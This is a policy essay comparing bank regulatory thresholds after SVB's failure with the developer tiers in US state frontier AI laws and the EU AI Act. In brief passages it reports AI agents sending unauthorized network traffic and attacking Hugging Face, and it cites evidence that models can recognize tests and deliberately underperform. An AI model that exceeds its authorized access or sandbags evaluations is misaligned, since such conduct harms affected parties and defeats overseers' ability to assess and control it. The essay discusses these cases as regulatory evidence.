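On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve voted six to one to seek comment on replacement proposals. Barr, who had stayed on as a governor, dissented. The staff estimated that the proposals would cut the main capital requirement by 4.8 percent for banks in Categories I and II, 5.2 percent for Categories III and IV, and 7.8 percent for smaller banks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026).

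Under the later proposal, a mid-sized bank that must hold $10 billion of capital today would have to hold about $9.5 billion. Under the 2023 plan, a bank facing the average increase would have needed $11.6 billion. The comparison is rough because that 16 percent increase was an average across all affected companies, including the largest. Still, within just over three years of SVB's failure, regulators had gone from proposing an increase to proposing a cut.

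Bowman, Barr's successor, says her staff judged each requirement separately, by whether it matched the risk and worked as regulators intended, rather than starting from a target for total capital. That is a sensible way to write a rule, but several small cuts can each look reasonable while no one examines the total. The staff did publish the totals, so outsiders can debate them.

EconoTimes reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve expected to finish the Basel rules and the related surcharge on global banks soon. The 2019 opt-out for unrealized losses remains in force until final rules change it.

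### The plan to update the thresholds

In a speech during her first week after confirmation, Bowman called on regulators and policymakers to rethink the thresholds, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman outlines priorities as Fed vice chair for supervision* (2025). Her main concern then was small banks, which she thought had become subject to requirements designed for the largest ones.

At a House Financial Services Committee hearing in December 2025, lawmakers and agency heads supported indexing thresholds, including those for enhanced prudential standards, which apply to larger banks, according to Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee reviews priorities and reforms of prudential regulators* (2025). The committee had also asked the regulators in a letter to reconsider how those standards apply to Categories II, III and IV. When the committee's chair, French Hill, asked about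 the letter, Bowman said she would review the framework to make sure it had the effect Congress intended in 2018, InsuranceNewsNet's *FINANCIAL SERVICES COMMITTEE CONDUCTS OVERSIGHT OF PRUDENTIAL REGULATORS* reports. Hill also asked whether Congress should require periodic reviews of the thresholds, and she agreed that indexing was critical, according to CREFC's *Prudential Regulator Hearing Highlights Bank Capital Reform*.

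By June 2026 the trade press was working out which banks would gain. Walker (2026), in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*, named Deutsche Bank's American business and American Express, both much larger than community banks, among the biggest beneficiaries.

Bowman announced on 6 October 2026 that the Board would consider proposals later that year to update fixed-dollar asset thresholds for inflation and economic growth, and then adjust them every five years. The Board would separately consider changes to the large-bank categories. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) notes that she did not specify a replacement threshold or any changes to the categories.

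Her testimony on 1 December added little detail. The Federal Reserve was still developing the proposal, which would cover regulations it issues alone. As of early December, it does not appear to have published a formal proposal, and outsiders cannot yet tell which year the indexing would start from, whether it would follow prices or GDP, or which banks would change category.

The Federal Reserve can change only some size thresholds by itself. It wrote the enhanced standards alone, so it could raise the $100 billion line for internal liquidity stress tests. It issued the liquidity coverage ratio and the capital rules jointly with the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, and would need their agreement to change either. Congress set the $250 billion threshold and required periodic stress tests for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. If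 only the Federal Reserve acted, a bank with $140 billion in assets might leave Category IV for some purposes and stay in it for others.

### Whether growth should change a bank's tier

The case for indexing is largely right. A bank that grows only as fast as the economy has not become more important to it, and should not face new duties just because prices rose. TD Cowen analyst Jaret Seiberg welcomed the plan for this reason in *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Banks add that old thresholds end up covering firms that lawmakers never meant to cover. Bowman said in December that some had not changed in four decades. One of her examples is a regulation on loans to a bank's insiders, last thoroughly updated in 1979. Consumer prices have more than quadrupled since then, so its limits need revision.

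Indexing could also make tiers better at identifying risky banks. A bank crosses an indexed threshold only if it grows faster than the economy, as SVB did, whereas any bank that keeps growing eventually crosses a fixed one. Rapid growth is a warning sign. Regular small updates might also weaken the case for large ones. If Congress had indexed the threshold in 2010, supporters of the 2018 law could not have complained that inflation was pushing ordinary regional banks under the stricter rules.

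These arguments are much weaker for the large-bank thresholds than for a rule from 1979. The $100 billion and $250 billion ones date from 2018, and Congress set them far above what growth since 2010 would have justified. Raising the $100 billion threshold to about $156 billion would add eight years of growth to that increase. It would also remove some banks from the tier all at once, including any that had grown into it quickly.

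Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, blames decisions by the Federal Reserve's board for the conditions that led to SVB's collapse. If he is right, raising the thresholds again would repeat the error. The evidence supports a more limited criticism, because the old rules would probably also have left SVB exposed to a run, and it is therefore doubtful that the 2019 changes explain the whole failure. But SVB, Signature and First Republic all had between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets when they got into trouble, and officials used emergency powers to protect uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature. A regulator who wants to exempt more banks of that size should have to explain why the next failure would be different.

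Bowman's criticism of size thresholds could lead to stricter treatment for some banks. According to Banking Dive, she has said that a single asset figure takes no account of a bank's "activities, business model, or risk profile". SVB is a good example of this problem. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader note that she accepts that a bank's risks could justify moving it to a stricter or lighter tier. A proposal based on this reasoning would raise the asset threshold for plain lenders and also put a fast-growing $70 billion bank with mostly uninsured deposits into a stricter tier. Her objection to size thresholds is sound, but it does not justify only raising them.

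### Who asks for changes, and what they have to prove

Banks steadily ask for looser rules. They know what each rule costs them and employ people to make the case, which sympathetic lawmakers and regulators then take up. Those who would pay for a failure have less reason to organize. A start-up with $5 million in a regional bank does not keep track of liquidity rules, and a competitor that might later share the cost of a rescue would also like lighter rules for itself.

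Tightening the rules requires a crisis and has to happen quickly. Regulators issued the 2023 proposals within six months of SVB's failure, but by eighteen months after the failure Barr had given up much of the capital package. Calls to rethink thresholds resumed nine months later. Congress likewise passed strict rules two years after the 2008 crisis and relaxed them eight years later, when banks were profitable and few were failing. Two cycles are not many, but the pattern is easy to explain, because banks see the cost of a safety rule in their accounts every quarter and cannot easily see the failures it prevents.

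The law also requires different evidence for tightening a rule than for loosening one. Any new rule, strict or lenient, has to go through public comment, and the agency has to give reasons that a court will accept. But since 2018 the Federal Reserve has also had to find that an enhanced standard is appropriate before applying it to a bank with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. It doesn't have to find that such a bank could fail safely before removing the standard. Regulators can therefore cite compliance costs and GDP figures to justify loosening a rule, but to tighten one they have to defend a forecast about a rare disaster.

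Automatic indexing would raise the threshold without anyone having to ask for an increase or show that it was safe. If nominal GDP grew at 5 percent a year, the threshold would rise by about 28 percent every five years. The Federal Reserve could keep automatic indexing and still require some evidence. Before each adjustment, it could publish a review of how the banks about to leave the tier fund themselves, how fast they have grown and what would happen to their uninsured depositors if they failed. It could then withhold the increase from banks that resembled SVB.

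## Lighter duties for smaller frontier AI developers

American banks have faced a size threshold for stricter safety rules since 2010, while comparable thresholds for developers of advanced AI date only from 2024. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on "frontier" models, roughly the largest general-purpose ones, and each law imposes most of its duties only on developers with large revenues. A developer that trains such a model but earns less is in the lower tier. The European Union's AI Act also has two tiers, but it sorts models by capability, regardless of the developer's revenue.

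### How the laws sort developers

The three American laws apply the same two tests. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a large company can't avoid the upper tier by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. A start-up counts as independent if a large company owns a minority stake in it but doesn't control it.

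The computing test already leaves out most of the industry. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A company that never trains a model this large has no duties under these laws, so even a lower-tier developer is small only compared with the leaders.

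The EU uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm of the kind the most capable models could cause. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A start-up with almost no revenue would face the full set of duties if its model exceeded that threshold.

The table below is based on the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and, for the EU, *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant articles.

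| Law | Threshold for the stricter tier | Added duties above it | Duties that remain below it | Power to bring in a firm early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in revenue last year | Published safety framework, risk summaries at each release, regular reports on internal use | Basic release report, incident reports within 15 days, no misleading claims about risk, no retaliation against whistleblowers | None; yearly advice to legislators |
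| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and fees | Basic release report, incident reports within 72 hours, no misleading claims about risk | None stated; a state office can add reporting rules |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit; framework and audit from 2028 | As in New York | None in the definitions; yearly advice from 2029 |
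| EU AI Act | Model presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Technical documents, information for firms that build on the model, copyright policy, summary of training data | Yes; the European Commission can designate a model |

In the EU's lower tier, a developer that releases its model under a free and open-source license is exempt from the first two of the remaining duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

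### What a smaller developer can leave out

Before releasing a frontier model it has trained, a company with $400 million in revenue must publish its web address, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these disclosures covers how dangerous the model is. If the company had $600 million in revenue, it would also have to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

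All three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain kinds of model behavior, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping the developer's control. The smaller company may not mislead the public about this risk, but it does not have to assess the risk or say anything about it.

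A smaller developer's main safety duty is to report "critical safety incidents". Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the 72-hour deadline in Illinois and New York is much shorter than California's 15 days. But the definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a smaller developer may not have to report one. Unlike a large developer, it also doesn't have to publish its plans for keeping the weights secure.

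There are few ways to enforce the duties that smaller developers still have. California's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, and New York's, up to $3 million for repeat violations, apply only to large developers. A smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under either act. Officials might have a remedy under another law, and a California employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue a frontier developer of any size.

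Illinois's audit requirement is the largest new difference between the tiers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the most significant departure from the other two states' laws. The law firm also treats Illinois's anonymous reporting channel for employees as an advance on California. This appears to be a mistake, because California's SB 53 already requires such a channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors. Both states require the channel only of large developers.

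### Who can change the tiers

An earlier version of California's bill would have let the state's attorney general adjust which developers it covered. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, this was meant to keep the law up to date with the technology while still covering only "well-resourced AI companies at the frontier". Legislators then replaced the power with yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology, according to a later analysis for the California State Assembly. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and no recommendation has any effect unless the legislature acts on it.

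Legislators made this change even though they expected the tiers to become outdated. SB 53's findings say that models from smaller companies or companies behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A new law takes months at best, but the attorney general could have written a regulation without waiting for a legislative session.

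New York narrowed its upper tier during the final negotiations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the original bill combined the 10²⁶ test with a requirement of more than $100 million in computing costs. The $140 million training run in the example would have met both tests, whatever the company's revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 adopted California's revenue test. Since a spending test is no vaguer than a revenue test, the wish to match California explains this change better than her objection does.

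A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which also oversees the state's banks, will administer the act. It can write rules to implement the act and consider extra reporting requirements. However, the statute defines a large developer and does not expressly let the office move a particular company into the upper tier.

The European Commission has that power over models and can designate one on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, as its *Article 51* explains. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, its training data and the computation used to train it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds the number of users and the model's access to tools, and notes that the Commission can change the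 computing threshold.

A developer can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission rejects arguments that lack enough evidence. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the updated text, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, still provides for designation.

### The federal bill

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026 (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The administration has tried to restrain state laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

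The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced in July with several colleagues. It would cover developers that train models above the same 10²⁶ threshold. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties, including risk frameworks, audits and incident reports, that vary with a developer's size.

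As introduced, the bill would also have stopped states from placing new duties on developers in those areas. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described them. If the original clause passed, Congress's tiers would largely replace the states'. Under Trahan's version, a lower-tier developer would have to meet whichever duties were stricter.

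### The reasons for relief

Legislators tiered SB 53's requirements partly to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the bill's findings. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, as it is for banks, so it takes a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. If risk staff, testing and an outside audit cost $10 million a year, a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue would spend half of it on them.

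But a start-up in the lower tier has, by definition, already paid for a very large training run. Next to $140 million for computing, $10 million for safety looks affordable. The cost argument is much stronger for companies whose training runs use fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but the computing test already exempts them. The cost argument also applies more to the audit than to an incident report or a short summary of known risks.

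Supporters of relief also worry that rules designed for the leading developers might reduce competition because only those developers could follow them. A market with fewer developers would depend more heavily on each one's judgment. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, argues that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. Keith reports this argument as part of his case for a single national standard. The argument is weaker for these three laws, which use identical thresholds and nearly identical duties.

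The third reason is that the largest developers pose most of the danger. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" and that the bill focuses on a handful of companies. This is a good argument for a computing threshold, because more computation generally produces a more capable model. It is a weaker argument for the revenue test, because a developer with $400 million in revenue and one with $40 billion may have trained equally powerful models, and a model's usefulness to someone making a weapon does not depend on its developer's sales.

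Revenue is some indication of danger, since a company with high sales usually has more users who might misuse its model. It can also afford to run many copies internally. But revenue is a poor guide to the risk from a single theft or a single malicious user.

### How far smaller developers trail the leaders

Relief for smaller developers is easier to defend if their models are well behind the leading ones. The best current evidence concerns "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that these models trail the leading ones by about four months in general capability, measured across many benchmarks. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

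On these figures, a capability that first appears in a leading model in January would appear in an open-weight model between May and August. The original developer can watch for misuse of its own service and block customers. But nobody can recall open weights that people have already downloaded, and users can remove many of the model's built-in safeguards.

Both estimates are imperfect guides to the lower tier. Some open-weight developers belong to very large companies, and others train with too little computation to count as frontier developers. Benchmarks can overstate the ability of a model whose developer prepared for that kind of test, so the gap on unfamiliar work may be longer. The leaders also keep their newest models private for a time, which hides part of their lead. The cyber result is more useful for judging danger because it covers a specific capability that could do serious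 harm.

A lag of several months is still useful because software companies can fix weaknesses that a leading model finds before weaker models can exploit them, and governments get some warning. But that warning helps only if the leading model's test results are published promptly and someone acts on them. California will review its definitions once a year, and in that time an open-weight model could move well past the previous year's leader.

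### A developer that grows ninefold in a year

The revenue test adds a delay of its own because it looks at the previous calendar year. The formula for SVB's growth during a transition period, threshold × yearly growth factor raised to the delay in years, works here too. Take a developer that earns exactly $500 million in 2027, which is just too little to count as large in 2028. If its revenue grows ninefold, its revenue for 2028 will be:

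$500 million × 9¹ = $4.5 billion

It can therefore earn nine times the threshold while staying in the lower tier for the whole year. A developer growing 20 percent a year would earn only $600 million in the year before moving up, and one growing 72 percent, SVB's average pace from 2019 to 2021, would earn $860 million.

Annual revenue also understates the developer's size at the end of the wait. If sales grew at a steady rate throughout, by December the developer would be selling at a rate of about $10 billion a year, some 20 times the threshold. Had it earned one dollar more in 2027, it would have entered the upper tier on 1 January 2028. The length of the delay thus depends partly on how its growth falls across calendar years.

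Growth this fast does occur. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reportedly went from about $1 billion to about $9 billion in annualized revenue during 2025. (Annualized revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so its actual 2025 revenue was lower than $9 billion.) Anthropic is not a lower-tier firm, and a company starting from $500 million may well find it harder to grow as quickly. Few companies have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, so only a handful could be in this position at a time.

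Illinois gives a newly large developer another 90 days before the audit requirement begins. If its sales were growing ninefold a year, they would rise by about another 70 percent in that time, and the first audit report would come even later.

The basic duties have no such delay, because the computing test applies as soon as a developer starts training a frontier model. Incident reporting would cover the fast-growing developer throughout. The larger gap concerns models released during the delay, because a developer has to publish risk summaries only when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one. A model released in December 2028 would not need a summary unless the developer later substantially modified it, although the published safety framework would have to cover it from 2029.

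SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider this kind of problem in its yearly recommendations. The department must look for definitions that let developers know earlier whether they are covered, and that outsiders can check. Under the revenue test, a company that begins training in the autumn may not know until the year ends which tier it will be in when it releases the model. Revenue is also hard for outsiders to check, since a private company does not normally publish its accounts.

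## Which banking lessons apply to AI developers

Several writers have used bank regulation as a model for regulating AI developers, but the main comparisons draw on general bank supervision, the reforms after the 2008 crisis, or the collapse of Credit Suisse, not on SVB. Any lesson from SVB for smaller AI developers is therefore an inference, and it holds only where a developer resembles a bank in the relevant way.

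### Published comparisons

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulation should focus on the company, as it often does in banking and insurance, more than on individual models or uses. A failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. They think AI developers are more like banks, because much of the danger depends on how a company guards its secrets, vets its staff and uses its own models. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

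In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes giving AI regulators the powers of bank supervisors, who can read internal documents, interview staff and decide when to intervene. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computation, unless the developer accepted supervision. Officials could then learn about the industry before writing rigid rules. Wills warns that supervisors may defer to companies that pay much better than the government, or use their discretion arbitrarily.

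In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) adapts six parts of the post-2008 bank rules to AI. For example, living wills become plans for shutting down a dangerous model, and the extra requirements for giant banks become extra requirements for "systemically important" developers.

The comparison became a public argument in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed "embedded evaluators", outside experts who would have employee-like access to a developer, and cited bank examiners as a precedent. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law scholar at the University of Wyoming, objected that examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business or limit its growth, while these evaluators could only investigate and report. Her comments appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story.

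*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) adds that a bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it dislikes, and that supervisors have a known series of steps from a question to an order. SVB complicates this view because its supervisors had independent funding, a series of steps and strong powers, yet got no further than written findings and a downgrade. The paper acknowledges the same problem at Credit Suisse, whose Swiss supervisor had expressed concerns for years but never used its strongest power.

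### Size as a measure of possible harm

SVB was in the lightest tier because the 2019 measurements did not capture almost anything unusual about it. *The Trouble With Bright Lines in Financial Regulation*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, cites SVB as one example of why asset size is only a rough guide to a bank's complexity and risk.

Size is an even rougher guide to the harm an AI developer could cause than to the harm a bank could cause. When a bank fails, the direct losses cannot exceed what it owes, and large banks owe more. But someone can steal or misuse an AI developer's model and cause harm even while the developer's business is thriving, and the developer's revenue does not limit that harm.

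Mehta proposes a score that tries to measure the possible harm more directly:

Effective compute-at-risk = training computation × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely connected system in the industry. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in revenue has a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which scores 0.5 for autonomy and 0.8 for reach. Suppose another developer, with $400 million in revenue, has a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which scores 1 for autonomy and 0.6 for reach. Both models have an overall score of 1.2 × 10²⁶, but the state laws would put the first developer in the upper tier and the second in the lower one.

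But the alternatives to size also have faults. The two factors in Mehta's score are estimates, and developers would have a reason to underestimate them. Training computation is easier to measure, but a threshold based on it can miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at coding and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Revenue and spending are at least fairly hard to hide from a regulator who can demand accounts.

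The bank evidence supports keeping size as a test and adding other measures to it. The old $10 billion foreign exposure test would have brought SVB under the strictest liquidity rule, even though foreign exposure had nothing to do with the bank's real weaknesses.

### Growth and transition periods

The rules that would have tested SVB's liquidity took effect about a year after the bank entered its size tier. The revenue test in the state AI laws creates a similar delay for a fast-growing developer. A developer's models can also change faster than its revenue, since one training run can give a company with no frontier model a powerful one.

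People may be slow to understand a danger even when they have full access to the system. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorized network traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. The researchers want developers to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review agreed in advance. If each model takes four months to build and six to review, a developer that never pauses will have finished a second model and be halfway through a third by the time the review of the first is complete.

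Growth is probably a weaker warning sign in AI than in banking. Studies of many bank failures link rapid growth to later trouble, but no comparable record exists for AI developers, and rising sales may mean that a product is useful. SVB's experience therefore supports starting the upper tier's duties sooner, but it does not show that fast-growing developers are dangerous.

### Weaknesses that many small firms share

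Rising interest rates hurt many banks at once in 2022, and rules that assessed each bank separately did little to account for this shared risk. Mehta sees the same gap in AI governance, which mostly deals with one model or one release at a time. Developers may share training data, cloud providers, software tools and testing methods, so a technique for getting around one model's safeguards may work on others.

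Suppose ten small developers each have 5 million users, and all use the same web-browsing tool. An attacker finds a way to make the tool reveal passwords. Each developer would report a problem affecting 5 million people, but 50 million would be at risk on the same day. The lower tier's release reports would not help officials see the connection, because those reports do not have to list outside components.

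Mehta proposes that a central body look for such patterns, such as the same attack succeeding at two or more developers within a reporting period. He concedes that nobody can yet measure these connections well and that banking regulators needed decades of reports before they could.

The lesson applies only partly to the lower tier of the state laws, because few companies have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and most small firms that share tools or models fall outside these laws. A shared flaw is also easier to fix in software than in banking. One repair to the browsing tool would protect all 50 million users, whereas no single repair could restore the value of ten banks' bonds.

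### Whether lighter rules weaken enforcement

The bank evidence for this lesson is the most disputed. Barr's reviewers thought tailoring had made examiners less assertive, while Starling blamed older habits. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, notes that people still disagree about whether the capital and liquidity rules themselves should have been stricter.

Officials may know little about a small AI developer when it grows into the upper tier. This danger is more plausible than lighter rules making examiners less strict, because AI developers have no resident government examiners. The large-bank supervisors who took over SVB inherited years of examinations, although the ratings were too generous. A state office that had received only a developer's contact details, release dates and intended uses would start with much less information.

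Voluntary evaluators do not fill this gap. They work mainly with the largest developers, which still decide much of what outsiders can examine, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access OpenAI had promised.

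A lighter tier can still have firm enforcement if its few duties carry civil penalties, which California and New York reserve for large developers.

### Pressure on thresholds

Congress raised the main bank threshold far more than economic growth could justify, and the Federal Reserve now plans to raise others. New York has already changed its AI threshold too, replacing a test based on computing costs with one based on revenue.

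A change to an AI threshold is not in itself evidence of industry influence, because a threshold that never changed would soon be a bad one. If the price of computation halves every two years, the $140 million training run from the earlier example will cost $35 million in four years, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations will cover much smaller companies. A fixed dollar threshold for banks tightens far more slowly, by about 18 percent over four years if the economy grows 5 percent a year.

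Mid-sized banks wanted relief for themselves, but in AI the pressure also comes from more than one side. Investors in start-ups want generous exemptions, while some critics suspect the largest developers of wanting strict rules that their rivals cannot afford. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes this accusation against Anthropic. But large developers also seek protection from regulation. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law. A legislature can't assume that opposing lobbies will cancel each other out, because both could accept a weak federal law that spares small developers and protects large ones from the states.

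### Where the comparison breaks down

Bank supervisors work inside large banks, can study a long record of failures, and have a balance sheet to check. Mehta points out that no accounting identity links an AI developer's capabilities to anything an auditor can add up, and that markets do not continually price the risk a developer creates. He worries that copying the ratios and tiers of bank regulation could give false assurance if the numbers behind them are guesses. SVB had impressive capital ratios until its last week, even though they came from a far more mature system of measurement.

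After SVB failed, the government could limit the damage with the deposit guarantees and emergency loans described in the Roosevelt Institute's *How 2018 Regulatory Rollbacks Set the Stage for the Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). It has no comparable tools for AI. It could compensate victims of a cyberattack, but no loan to a developer would stop a harmful model from working.

A guarantee can stop a bank run because the run depends on what depositors believe. Reassuring the public does not stop a dangerous model from spreading, because the model can be copied whatever people believe. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a supervisor then has no company to work inside. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for registration and reporting, had already identified that it is hard to stop capabilities from spreading.

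These differences make it more important to check an AI model before release than to check a bank before it grows, because officials have fewer remedies after a release. They also make it harder to know which checks work. Bank regulators can compare many failed banks with many survivors, while AI regulators would have to choose tests using a few incidents and much theory. The case for collecting information about smaller developers early is therefore stronger than the case for any particular set of detailed safety rules.

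### The case for generous relief

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, so it has an interest in light rules for them. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, the firm argues that revenue identifies the companies able to bear heavier duties, and that badly chosen thresholds could leave the market to a few powerful firms. 凤凰网 reports that Hill makes the same argument about constant supervision. One risk Mehta lists for his own scheme is compliance costs that only large firms can afford.

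Complying with regulation takes staff as well as money. If a developer with 60 employees needs six people to write reports and answer auditors, that takes up a tenth of its staff, and some of them may be engineers who would otherwise work on safety. A developer with 6,000 employees can hire specialists to do this work.

Lighter rules for smaller developers also let officials concentrate on the leading ones. An office with 20 experts can assign four to each of five large developers. If it also has to supervise 15 smaller developers just as closely, each developer gets one expert. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this argument, and the thin staffing of SVB's regional examinations supports it.

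Supporters of relief can also cite SVB's failure, because the old rules probably would not have saved the bank. The failure is therefore poor evidence that giving every firm the largest firms' duties would make the public safe. American Action Forum also argues that capital rules strict enough for a bank to survive a run of that size would leave banks unable to lend. That goes too far, because a bank with steadier funding or shorter-term bonds might never have faced such a run.

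Finally, a small developer may add little danger if anyone can already download an equally capable model. Where this is true, it is a strong reason for lighter rules, but it does not justify exempting a developer from the testing that can show whether it is true. The arguments about cost also do not justify letting a company conceal an incident without a fine.

### Basic reporting for every frontier developer

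The most modest design would keep a light tier but require every frontier developer to report serious incidents, summarize any tests for dangerous capabilities, and list the main outside components it uses. Developers would have to report stolen model weights even if no one had been hurt yet, as well as incidents during training and internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

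Basic reporting would have changed little for SVB. The bank already published accounts, and its supervisors had detailed data and a long list of findings, but no one acted on them. AI regulators, by contrast, do not yet have the basic data.

If the work took two full-time employees at $300,000 each, it would cost $600,000 a year, or 0.15 percent of revenue for a developer with $400 million in sales and 3 percent for one with $20 million. The design could fail if nobody reads the reports, or if companies write them too vaguely to reveal anything. A fine that rises with revenue would deter concealment without bankrupting a small firm for filing late.

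### Triggers based on growth or tested capability

A growth trigger could have helped SVB, provided examiners also looked at its bonds. If the Federal Reserve had examined any bank with at least $50 billion in assets as a large bank once it grew by more than 50 percent in a year, SVB would have met that test by the end of 2020. That was before it took in $88 billion of new deposits in 2021 and at least six months before it entered Category IV.

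The spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest for AI developers is usefully forward-looking because it includes what a developer plans to spend this year. Such a trigger adds little cost until it applies, since a company already has a budget. However, companies would supply their own forecasts and could keep them just under the threshold. Revenue growth is harder to disguise but is a less informative sign of danger.

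A capability trigger would measure danger more directly. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei has called for mandatory outside tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A developer whose model showed dangerous ability in any of these areas could move into the upper tier regardless of its revenue. If the tests cost $2 million, they would add about 1.4 percent to the cost of the $140 million training run. A government institute could run them free of charge for the smallest developers.

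The closest equivalent for SVB would have been a test of what the bank would have left if interest rates rose sharply and uninsured depositors withdrew their money. Such a test would very likely have exposed the bank's weakness in 2021. But the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates. AI tests could also miss the real danger, and Mehta cites evidence that some models can recognize a test and deliberately do badly on it.

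Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers might also avoid looking for abilities that would bring them new duties. The law would therefore have to require every frontier developer to undergo tests chosen by outsiders. When SVB ran its own tests, its managers twice eased the assumptions after bad results. Mehta proposes publishing standard scoring rules, as bank regulators do to limit how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement.

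### Short transitions and early entry

A shorter transition would have helped SVB mainly by starting its internal liquidity tests in the summer of 2021, while it could still build up cash from new deposits.

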